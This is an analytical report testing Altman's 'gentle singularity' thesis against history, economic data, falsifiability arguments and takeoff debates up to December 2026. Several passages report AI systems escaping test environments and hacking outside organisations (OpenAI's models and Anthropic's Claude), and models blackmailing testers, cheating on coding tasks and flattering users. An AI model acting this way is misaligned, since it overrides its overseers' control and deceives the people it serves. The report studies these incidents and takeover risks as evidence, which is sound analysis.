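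Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. By David's figures, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Manufacturing productivity growth surged only in the 1920s, about forty years after Pearl Street opened. David attributed about half of that acceleration to electric motors.

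Owners had good reasons to wait, since a working steam plant was expensive to scrap and few engineers knew how to design an electric one. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that draws on David's study, adds that regulations did not loosen enough for manufacturers to experiment until after 1914–17. Steam had also been slow, bringing gains only after 1830 according to the historian Nicholas Crafts, cited by the IMF (2025), because the industries using it were at first too small to affect the whole economy.

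ChatGPT came out four years ago. In 1886, four years after the Pearl Street power station opened, very few factory workers would have noticed any effect of electricity on their jobs.

The comparison between electrification and AI has limits. People don't have to replace old machinery like steam engines to adopt a chatbot, and they can use a new model on the day of its release. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 used AI tools by late 2024, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had. AI may also be able to help redesign a firm, which an electric motor couldn't do, and that would shorten the slowest part of the process. But people would still have to agree on who does what and who loses their position, which takes time even with good advice.

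### An ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor turned this history into a general argument. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, two months before Altman's. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that AI is a tool that people can and should control, and that it will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Their argument has four steps:

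1. AI reaches society in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit.
2. AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it. Its effects on society therefore depend on the later stages.
3. Many of the limits at those stages lie outside the AI systems, in regulation, habits and the need for many people to act together. A better model doesn't remove them, even if an AI designed it.
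4. AI will therefore take decades to transform the economy and society, even if its abilities keep improving quickly.

In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. Language models are the invention, and AI code editors are a product. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps for themselves. Full adaptation would mean software tailored to every user.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the second step by distinguishing deployment (making a tool available) from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in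 2024. These figures are old by the standards of AI, but they show how adoption can be reported as rapid while a visit to the doctor stays much the same.

On this view, people should have expected a quiet 2026. When forecasters who expect fast change asked the two what 2027 would look like, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". Their argument does not rely on AI progress stalling. They write that people should not adopt their view because a model disappoints, or reject it because of a breakthrough.

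The argument depends most on the third step, and its proponents have become more careful about it. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, STABL, that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They now call advanced AI "transformative" and say that institutions need serious reform, though they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. In an early test, they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended research.

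Those results bear on how soon AI could do research alone, but they don't establish the third step, which is about what happens after a much more capable AI exists.

### The calm before the storm

Mowshowitz writes that if takeoff has started, the normality of daily life is the "calm before the storm". He thinks the world will look strange only once superintelligence is built, so life can feel normal even when that is close.

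He also thinks the tools of June 2025 could already have made life much stranger. He wonders why he has seen so few scams, deepfakes and cyberattacks, and so few giant productivity gains. His main answer is that "People Don't Do Things" and don't know what is possible. He includes himself, since he hadn't found time to work out everything OpenAI's o3 could do for him. He suggests that people say they are used to AI so that they can ignore most of it and get on with their day.

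Despite their difference in tone, Mowshowitz and Narayanan could agree about why 2025 was quiet, because people who never explore their tools are a standard cause of slow diffusion. They disagree about whether AI can spread widely before such people change their habits. An established firm must reorganise before AI can transform it, but a new firm can build itself around AI and take the old firm's customers. Electricity similarly spread first in fast-growing industries that were building new plants anyway. If AI agents can run most of a business, the habits of existing firms will delay change for less time than the habits of steam-age factory owners did.

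*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that the impacts may arrive gradually "at first", but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. As late as November 2026, Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Both sides can accept that description of the first four years of adoption.

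### What economists could measure by late 2026

In June 2025, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in the newsletter Faster, Please!, found no sign of a rapid transformation in broad economic data or business adoption. The only signs were chief executives' statements and the amount companies were investing. Economists can now measure more, though most of what they find is still investment.

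Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used a Federal Reserve model to simulate the US economy without the surge in data centres (Furman, 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*). Spending on data centres and their equipment now comes to about 2.5% of US output. About 1.3 points of that is above the earlier trend, but roughly one point goes on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output. He therefore estimates that the build-out has raised output by only about 0.3%, and that the build-out and the accompanying stock market boom have together raised it by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

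These estimates cover only extra spending, not productivity, which is output per hour of work. Furman describes the signs that AI has raised productivity as "debatable and not large". In a July interview for the Chinese business news service Yicai, he said that American labour productivity had grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and that AI had perhaps contributed half a percentage point in total (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*). That would be about a thirtieth of the whole rise. He expects annual productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Output per hour would double in 28 years at 2.5% growth and in about seven at 10%.

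Other economists find a small effect too. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) traces most of the pickup to a few industries and finds that AI adoption explains little of it.

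Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries from around the same time, in which 69% of businesses reported using it. The samples differ, and a firm where someone occasionally consults a chatbot may count as a user in one survey but not in another. Carollo and colleagues say that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

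### What the averages hide

A small average change in productivity can hide larger changes at individual firms that partly cancel out. Furman told 冯 that firms currently fall into three groups. Most have not really used AI on a large scale. Some have hired people to find out how to use it, without results so far, so their productivity has fallen. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. Suppose that a tenth of firms become 10% more productive, a fifth become 3% less productive and the rest stay the same. If the firms are of equal size, average productivity rises by 0.4%.

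The unemployment rate has the same weakness. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so the 0.3-point fall in Furman's simulation amounts to about half a million people. If AI had put half a million others out of work over the same period, the spending boom would have offset the loss and the unemployment rate would not have moved. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a steady unemployment rate doesn't rule it out.

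The unemployment rate is also a poor measure of how hard it is to get a first job. In a February speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) described unemployment as close to its long-run level even though the economy had created almost no jobs, on balance, over the previous year. The rate stayed steady because the labour force had hardly grown either. Such a labour market is much less comfortable for people who need a job than for those who have one.

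The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI can do, then used payroll records covering millions of American workers to track employment in each age group after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations. The decline appeared mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it.

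The comparison accounts for anything that affected a whole firm, such as higher interest rates, but it can't fully exclude causes specific to junior staff in those occupations. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, said that firms which blame layoffs on AI are using it as an excuse for having hired too many people. He sees no material effect on employment so far and points to radiology, where AI can read scans but hospitals want more radiologists than before, because each can now handle many more images.

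Carollo and colleagues find small, mixed effects on the labour market as a whole, but some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the transition to come later. If young workers in exposed occupations make up 2% of everyone employed, a 13% fall in their employment reduces total employment by only about a quarter of one per cent.

Employers can also stop needing junior staff without dismissing anyone. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council of Economic Advisers did under his leadership with 35, who ranged from recent graduates to experienced academics. This is one manager's judgement rather than a measurement, and many of his friends and former colleagues disliked an earlier version of the claim. Altman expects experts to remain much better than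 novices as long as they embrace the new tools. But people become experts partly by doing the work that Furman would now give to AI, so novices could lose one way of gaining expertise.

### Mathematics has fewer delays

AI may change one profession abruptly before it changes others, and mathematics is a likely case. In August Axios reported that a new OpenAI model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Carollo and colleagues cite another result from the same period, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

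Most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe have little effect in mathematics. A proof needs no factory, clinical trial or licence, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language. So within weeks, a new model can change which thesis topics are worth pursuing.

A doctoral student can spend years on one problem, so a single AI result may end a project that most people never hear about. The number of jobs might not fall, since universities may keep hiring people to teach and to explain what AI systems have proved.

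### Getting used to it

Research on other kinds of change supports Altman's account of habituation. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, studied more than two billion social media posts from the United States. They examined how the number of posts about the weather in each county varied with how unusual the temperature was for the time of year. Unusual temperatures prompted more posts at first, but fewer once they had recurred for several years. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

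Altman asks readers to look back on the years from 2020 to 2025. If people's sense of what is normal for AI shifts as quickly as their sense of normal weather, it would have shifted a lot over that period, so those years would feel uneventful even if a great deal had changed.

Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of the posts and found that extreme temperatures still made them more negative after people had stopped remarking on the weather. Altman's "pretty used to it" could describe the same state, in which people no longer find conditions noteworthy but still suffer from them.

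Losing a job is harder to get used to. Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004), in *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction*, used a survey that followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. Life satisfaction dropped sharply when people became unemployed and then partly recovered. On average it did not return to its earlier level, even after they found work again. These results suggest that people adapt only partly to unemployment, whereas Altman says they can adapt to almost anything.

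Narayanan and Kapoor think AI adoption can also feel faster than it is. In the 1990s people had years to get used to the internet before they could afford a computer and a connection. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use them, and others keep telling them they will fall behind if they don't. Adoption then feels like "a tsunami" even when most people decide against it. People's calm or alarm is therefore not a reliable measure of how much AI has changed.

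### Gentle for whom?

Altman wrote that "most of us" were used to AI, and Mowshowitz asked who "us" was. He thought the claim was clearly false for the world or the United States, and doubtful even for Altman's readers. He also objected to Altman's picture of the 2030s, in which people still love their families and swim in lakes, because people did these things in 1000 BCE. By that standard, life could seem normal after almost any upheaval that people survived.

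So far the change has been gentlest for people with secure jobs and shares. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Those seven have more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. Anyone whose pension is invested in a broad fund has benefited without doing anything.

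Other people face higher costs that they may never connect with AI. Furman says the extra spending came when the economy was already at full employment, which pushes up interest rates and makes housing harder to finance. Carollo and colleagues find that data centre demand has raised memory chip prices, and that software has also become more expensive, by enough to affect overall inflation. A young programmer looking for a first job and a first home may have particular difficulty with both.

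The "barely felt" part of Altman's fourth claim therefore holds for most people up to December 2026, but probably fails for some early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. It could remain true for most people each year even if AI eventually disrupts most people's work. For example, if AI disrupted the work of a different, randomly chosen 2% of people each year, 98% would report little change in any given year, but more than half would be affected at some point in a forty-year career.

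## Can the thesis be shown to be wrong?

If most people can truthfully say each year that little has changed, even as a great deal changes over their lifetimes, then no single year's reports can count against the gentle singularity thesis. Critics complain more generally that whatever happens, a believer can call it a gentle singularity.

### How the charge works

The complaint has three premises:

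1. Nobody has defined the key terms of the thesis.
2. The thesis predicts that life will feel normal during the singularity, so a quiet year can't count against it.
3. Supporters can treat any new AI capability as a sign that the singularity has arrived.

Critics conclude that no possible observation would count against the thesis.

Marcus presses the first premise. He complains that none of the executives who have announced the singularity has said what it is, and that as far as he knows he was the only person who asked. News coverage of Altman's July 2026 remark supports his complaint, because each outlet had to supply its own definition, and AI could meet one of the following four without meeting the others. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman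 thinks the singularity is already here*, defines it as the point at which AI surpasses humans. For The Week, it is the point at which people no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement, and for Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, it is the point at which they can no longer predict that self-improvement.

Riemer and Peter think "singularity" has a precise meaning, taken from Vinge, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. But their definition is narrower than Vinge's, since two of his four routes to the singularity involve raising human intelligence.

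Marcus weakens his own charge by testing several definitions. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to outdo experts at everything, so Marcus uses ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. By his count in the summer of 2026, AI could do at most two of the ten, though that number may well have risen since. He also finds that people have not merged with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil expects, and have not lost the ability to foresee what comes next. He could reach these verdicts only because each definition gives a testable claim. The thesis escapes testing only if its supporters may switch definitions after one fails.

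The second premise is true only of short periods. Altman also predicts that the 2030s will be "wildly different from any time that has come before" in some very important ways. If 2040 turns out much like 2025, he will have been wrong, even if everyone feels calm.

The third premise comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez. In Kurzweil's version, the singularity is an unmistakable break. In Altman's, the transformation begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, so each new capability could be another sign of it. Elon Musk reasoned similarly in July 2026 when, according to Live Science, he pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping from a test environment would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its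 own goals and sustain itself. An AI system can fail this test, as OpenAI's models did, since the company was able to shut them down.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because quiet years and new capabilities are not the only possible outcomes. AI could stop improving for a decade, or upheaval could come faster than anyone can manage, and either would seem to contradict Altman. A defender could reconcile them with the thesis only by using its terms loosely, for instance by calling the stall a flat stretch of the curve and the upheaval one of the "very hard parts" that Altman mentions. The charge therefore rests mostly on the lack of definitions, and a supporter could answer much of it by defining the terms.

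### Popper's criterion and the five claims

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if it rules out something we could observe. His favourite example was general relativity, because astronomers who measured how far the sun's gravity bent starlight during the 1919 eclipse could have found a different angle from the one Einstein had calculated. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who could trace both a man's attempt to drown a child and another man's death in saving one to feelings of inferiority. A theory that fits every outcome gives no reason to expect one over another. Popper said that observation cannot test such theories, but not that they are false or meaningless.

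Altman's five claims differ so much in what they rule out that a single verdict on the essay would be misleading.

Altman's claim that humanity has passed a point of no return would be wrong if the main governments stopped companies from training more capable models and kept the ban in force for twenty years. The claim is much harder to confirm, because people who continue developing AI may still have been able to stop. It also needs a time limit, or a defender could call any halt temporary.

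**Takeoff has started.** If this means that AI is speeding up AI research, METR could have refuted it in October 2026 by finding that Anthropic's progress was no faster than before. If it means that humanity is on its way to superintelligence, only the arrival of superintelligence can confirm it, because a process that stalls halfway would not have been a takeoff. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. Such a claim is still falsifiable, but the answer comes too late for anyone who has to act on it.

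**Progress follows one smooth curve.** This is the easiest of the five claims to refute once someone names a measure. Epoch AI found a jump in three measures, which is some evidence against it. But Altman never names a measure, so he could reply that he meant a different curve.

**Living through the change will feel manageable.** This claim would be hard to prove wrong. Altman qualifies it with "probably", accepts that whole classes of jobs will go, and expects that even on his preferred path "some things will go really wrong". Marcus calls the essay self-contradictory, but Altman's two statements about the 2030s are strictly consistent because they concern different aspects of life. Together, though, they rule out almost nothing, since every decade resembles the one before it in some important ways and differs from it in others.

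**The outcome will be good if developers solve alignment and access spreads widely.** Only a bad outcome after both conditions have been met could refute this claim. Altman describes solving alignment as a robust guarantee that AI systems will act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". Nearly any outcome that people collectively regret would then show that nobody had solved alignment, which makes the claim almost true by definition. The claim would be easier to refute if alignment meant only that an AI system does what its user asks. A cheap superintelligence that obeyed everybody would also obey terrorists, so wide access could lead to disaster even with alignment solved.

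### How much a normal year can show

Probability theory offers a less strict standard than Popper's, because evidence can support a claim without settling it. To revise your beliefs using Bayes' rule, you multiply the probability you gave each hypothesis by how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose that in early 2025 someone gives a 30% probability to a gentle singularity being under way, 20% to an abrupt one still to come, and 50% to there being none. Under each possibility, life in 2025 is about 90% likely to be normal. The year passes normally. Multiplying each probability by 0.9 gives 27%, 18% and 45%, and rescaling these to add up to 100% returns the original 30%, 20% and 50%, so the normal year hasn't helped her tell which possibility is true.

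The table continues the example with two more observations. The likelihoods are only illustrative, and each row starts from the result of the row above.

| Observation | Likelihood if gentle | Likelihood if abrupt later | Likelihood if none | Probabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life in 2025 is normal | 90% | 90% | 90% | 30%, 20%, 50% |
| AI makes new discoveries in 2026 | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40%, 27%, 33% |
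| AI research runs almost without people, and two years later most people are still coping | 60% | 10% | 2% | 88%, 10%, 2% |

The discoveries make some kind of singularity more likely, but the odds of a gentle one versus an abrupt one stay at three to two. Only the last observation can distinguish the two, and nobody can make it until AI research runs almost without people.

A normal year counts against some views. In 2020, many people might have expected near-AGI by 2025 to bring turmoil. Suppose a hypothesis that predicts such turmoil gives normal life a 10% chance, and an equally probable rival gives it 90%. After a normal year, the rival would be nine times as probable. Altman can therefore fairly say that the calm has refuted people who expected turmoil by now, though not those who expect it later.

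Someone might also object that 90% is too high for an abrupt singularity, because visible crises would come first. If the likelihood of a normal 2025 were 60% instead, a normal year would raise the odds of a gentle singularity over an abrupt one by a factor of 1.5. That is real evidence, but it depends on the assumption that crises would precede an abrupt takeoff, which Vinge, for one, did not share.

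### The predictions with dates

Altman wrote in June 2025 that systems able to figure out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and they did. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is enough to show this, and 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of a December interview with Altman, reports a discussion of how swarms of ten thousand AI agents complete mathematical proofs that people could not. His prediction that robots which can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027 is still open. It would be hard to prove wrong, because factory robots have welded cars for decades and "may" allows for failure. According to 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman has since talked about a more demanding milestone, a "ChatGPT moment" when robots reach the general public, which he expects in two to three years.

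Altman deserves credit for the 2026 prediction, which was a definite claim about capability. But like the second row of the table, it supports only the claim that progress is rapid, not the claim that it is gentle, because anyone who expects an abrupt takeoff also expected AI to make discoveries before it.

### Past it, in it, or on the eve of it

In June 2025 Altman said humanity was past the event horizon. On the podcast Relentless in July 2026, he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and added, "This is the moment." Stanciuc reports that on 6 December 2026, in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, Altman agreed with what he called the San Francisco crowd that "we are on the eve of the singularity". It is unclear whether any single meaning of "singularity" makes all three statements true.

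If the singularity is the period in which AI speeds up its own development, the July statement was arguably true. But then the period had already begun by December, so the December statement that it was about to begin was false. If the singularity requires a machine that beats the best humans at everything, the December statement may be true and the July one was false. Kurzweil's definition, a period of irreversible change, has the same problem as the first.

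Those two statements fit better with a definition that lets people leave the singularity again, such as The Week's, in which people can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement. If the companies had slowed down in the autumn and everyone else had caught up, humanity could have been in the singularity in July and back on the eve of it in December. But this definition does not fit the claim of June 2025, which describes a state from which nothing returns.

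Anyone who was in the singularity in July was still in it in December, unless people can leave it, in which case passing the event horizon did not trap them. A defender could say that the point of no return is about something else, such as the eventual arrival of superintelligence, but then the event horizon and the singularity are no longer parts of the same metaphor.

The most natural defense is that Altman might be using "singularity" for both a period we are in and an event we are waiting for, just as "Christmas" names both a season and a day. People often talk this loosely on podcasts. But his essay describes the singularity as happening "bit by bit", which leaves little room for a separate event. His excited "This is the moment" in July 2026 is also odd, because in 2017 he objected that the word "singularity" implies a single moment.

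AI became more capable between July and December, yet Altman moved the singularity from the present into the future. Perhaps the present looked like a prelude once he had worked with OpenAI's newest internal models. 凤凰网 quotes him as saying that those models had convinced him that most human intuitions about the limits of AI are wrong. A year earlier he would have insisted that no machine could prove an encryption scheme unbreakable, and now he does not know. If that is why he moved the singularity, his standard for it rose as AI improved, and listeners can't know whether it will rise again.

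In the same interview, Altman said the strangest part of living through the change was his sense of time. He said people in 2000 could predict 2020 quite accurately, and people in 2020 could roughly predict 2025, but he can't say anything about 2029 with confidence. This is awkward because the appeal of a smooth curve is that it lets people extrapolate, and his 2025 essay contains forecasts for 2030 and 2035. He still calls the trend certain and says only the order of the inventions is unpredictable. But a trend without dates or specific inventions rules out very little. If even the head of OpenAI can see only two years ahead, the future he describes is closer to Vinge's singularity than to Kurzweil's.

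#### Hassabis's foothills

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, chose a more cautious image. He closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, reports that Hassabis and his colleagues had debated the line.

Marcus considers "foothills" the safer claim. This is partly because nobody can refute it yet, since the present would look much the same whether or not a singularity followed. By Popper's standard, that would be a weakness. But Hassabis also gives dates. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he predicts that AGI could arrive within four years or sooner. At an event held by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills.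 Because he says "could", he won't necessarily be wrong if AGI has not arrived by 2030. But if people in 2036 see nothing special about 2026, he will have been plainly wrong. Altman gives no such date for his "past" and "in".

In 1993, Vinge saw the need for dates. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising intelligent machines within thirty years. Vinge therefore replaced "during the next thirty years" with a statement that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The later date can be checked in just over four years.

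### Does it have to be a forecast?

A defender can reply that the gentle singularity is a way of interpreting events and was never meant to predict them. The term "Industrial Revolution" caught on when much of the change had already happened and forecasts nothing, but it helps people see steam engines, factories and growing cities as parts of one process. Talk of a gentle singularity might similarly help people see cheap chatbots, automated research and vanishing entry-level jobs as connected. It could also discourage them from waiting for a dramatic event before taking AI seriously. Quiroz-Gutierrez makes a related point about the Hugging Face break-in, which he thinks shows less about whether the singularity has arrived than about how hard it may be to recognise.

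Popper would have accepted much of this. He thought untestable ideas often guide research and sometimes become testable later, as atomism did more than two thousand years after the Greeks proposed it.

But a nurse deciding whether to retrain, or a minister planning unemployment insurance, needs a forecast of the next ten years, which even a helpful interpretation of the past five doesn't provide. Altman also makes predictions. He gives years, uses words such as "likely" and "may", and tells readers what living through the change will probably feel like. The reply defends only his way of describing events, so his predictions still have to be tested like anyone else's.

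### The same charge against stories of doom

Altman's defenders can also point out that his most alarmed opponents face the same charge. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes it against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like today's methods will end up with goals alien to ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

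Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, ask that a theory of how training shapes AI also make testable predictions about the AI we have. If it makes predictions only about future superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little about its goals, because companies train it to sound friendly. Barnett and his co-authors answer that we could dismiss anyone's good behaviour this way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence of a plot.

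Yudkowsky and Soares do list some real incidents in an online appendix, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users. Barnett and colleagues object that these behaviors are thoroughly human, so they fit human drives better than alien ones. The objection is reasonable but hard to reconcile with their main charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, because if the incidents count against the theory, it can be falsified. Marcus has the same difficulty when he says both that "singularity" is undefined and that we have not reached it. A theory can be both untestable and contradicted by the evidence only if it has two versions, one vague and one definite.

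When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers defended the book's method. One argued that the dangerous behaviour may not show up until AI is very capable, so people have to reason about it in advance, and complained that when researchers provoke such behaviour in current models, sceptics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence counts, and noted that Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument years ago. A third commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or what they supposedly imply, which would require both sides to agree beforehand on what evidence would settle the bet.

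The defenders are right that a claim about future machines can be true before anyone can test it, and a good argument is some reason to believe it. But confidence is harder to justify, for Altman as much as for Yudkowsky and Soares, because both sides expect roughly the same present. Altman takes useful, mostly well-behaved AI and calm streets as the normal course of a gentle singularity, while Yudkowsky and Soares take them as how things look until AI is strong enough to win. Present evidence therefore can't show which account of the future is right, and the charge against the book doesn't support the essay.

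Barnett and colleagues do suggest one way of telling them apart. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers get a single try, because everything has to work the first time AI is strong enough to kill us. Their critics expect a long middle stage in which AI systems, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. During that stage, people would see problems and correct them. If this is right, failures should grow gradually and fixes should keep up. In the summer of 2026, days after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic revealed that Claude had escaped from a locked-down test and hacked several outside organisations. Two such incidents in one month fit a middle stage of visible and correctable failures, but they would also fit the approach of something worse, so the incidents of the next few years matter more.

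### What would count against each claim

Altman has set no thresholds, so the ones below are this report's own. Other people could reasonably choose different ones, but they should do so before the results come in.

| Claim | What would count against it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No return | Governments halt the training of more capable models, verify the halt and keep it up for ten years | No such halt; Anthropic has postponed one training run by at least six weeks |
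| Takeoff has started | AI's contribution to the pace of AI research shrinks, or people still do most of that research in 2035 | At one laboratory, AI has probably raised the pace by more than half |
| One smooth curve | On a measure named beforehand, the pace triples within a year, or two years pass without progress | Several measures bent upwards around 2024, by less than this |
| Manageable | Two years after losing work to AI, most of those affected have found nothing comparable, or most people in national surveys say they can't cope | Small effects overall, with signs of harm to young workers in exposed jobs |
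| Good if aligned and widely shared | AI does what its users and developers intend, access is wide, and great harm follows anyway | Neither condition met |

Testing whether progress is smooth needs the most care. A company's capability score can jump when the company releases a larger model or the benchmark changes, so the measure should combine several tests and companies and keep a fixed scale.

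Signs of irreversibility could appear before a ban fails. In the Forbes article that The Week quotes, Szczerba advises business owners to know what their AI systems can do today without supervision, and what evidence would show autonomy growing faster than their controls. A company could record how much work its agents finish without a person checking it, and what share of deliberately planted errors its staff catch. If the amount of unchecked work keeps rising while the share of errors caught falls, the company is losing its ability to supervise. If that share holds steady as the agents take on more, its staff still have control and have not passed Altman's event horizon in the sense that would matter most.

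## Does gradual change mean manageable change?

People can keep control of AI agents more easily if the agents improve slowly, because supervisors have time to notice errors and change how they work. Altman applies similar reasoning to society. He argues in his essay that the singularity is manageable because it happens bit by bit and people can adapt to almost anything. Even if he is right about the pace, he still has to show that people can manage gradual change and that the outcome will be good if they do.

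### OpenAI's case for a slow takeoff

Altman argued for gradual change in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023. He wrote that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe". He argued that if OpenAI released weaker systems first, it would not have to get everything right in one attempt. Users would learn what the systems do well and badly, governments would have time to write rules, and people could work out together what they wanted from AI while little was at stake. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) summarises the idea as letting people get used to the technology and expose its flaws quickly. Altman still held a similar view in August 2026, when he told a podcaster that "society and the model will evolve together", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026).

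The 2023 post added that many people at OpenAI thought the safest future combined an early start with a slow takeoff. If companies reached AGI only after stockpiling chips, they could immediately run far more copies of it, and takeoff would be faster. That argument weakens as companies build data centres faster, because more chips will exist when AI can do research alone.

Aviation shows how well gradual correction can work. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a co-author found in 2024 that the risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Investigators examined the crashes, and airlines and manufacturers changed their procedures and designs. AI companies have corrected some failures in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI began to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it, after users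 complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. Correction worked in both cases because people could see the failure and could still fix it.

The 2023 post also contained two warnings that the 2025 essay leaves out. OpenAI expected that even a transition that started slowly would go quickly in its final stages, and that companies would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, perhaps by limiting how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. In May 2023 Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever suggested a possible agreement to cap how much frontier capability could grow each year. They wanted a democratic process to set the limits on such systems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports. In 2023, then, Altman treated a slow takeoff as something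 people might have to bring about.

### Warning time and response time

The longer people need to respond to a change, the slower it must be to remain manageable. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this as a rule for encryption. If data must stay secret for X years, and moving to a new system takes Y years, then the old system must stay secure for at least X + Y years. If X is seven and Y is five, people have to start moving 12 years before anyone can break the old system. The rule applies whether codebreaking improves smoothly or in jumps.

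Encryption became a real example in late 2026. According to another 凤凰网 article, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption, and eight technology companies, including these two, brought forward their own move to new systems to the first half of 2027. Altman said he knew of no imminent crisis. Ben Horowitz, the venture capitalist interviewing him on 6 December, called encryption an early warning sign. In 凤凰网's translation of the exchange, Horowitz said the upgrade would be harmless with enough time, but the consequences would be serious if the old system failed before its replacement was ready.

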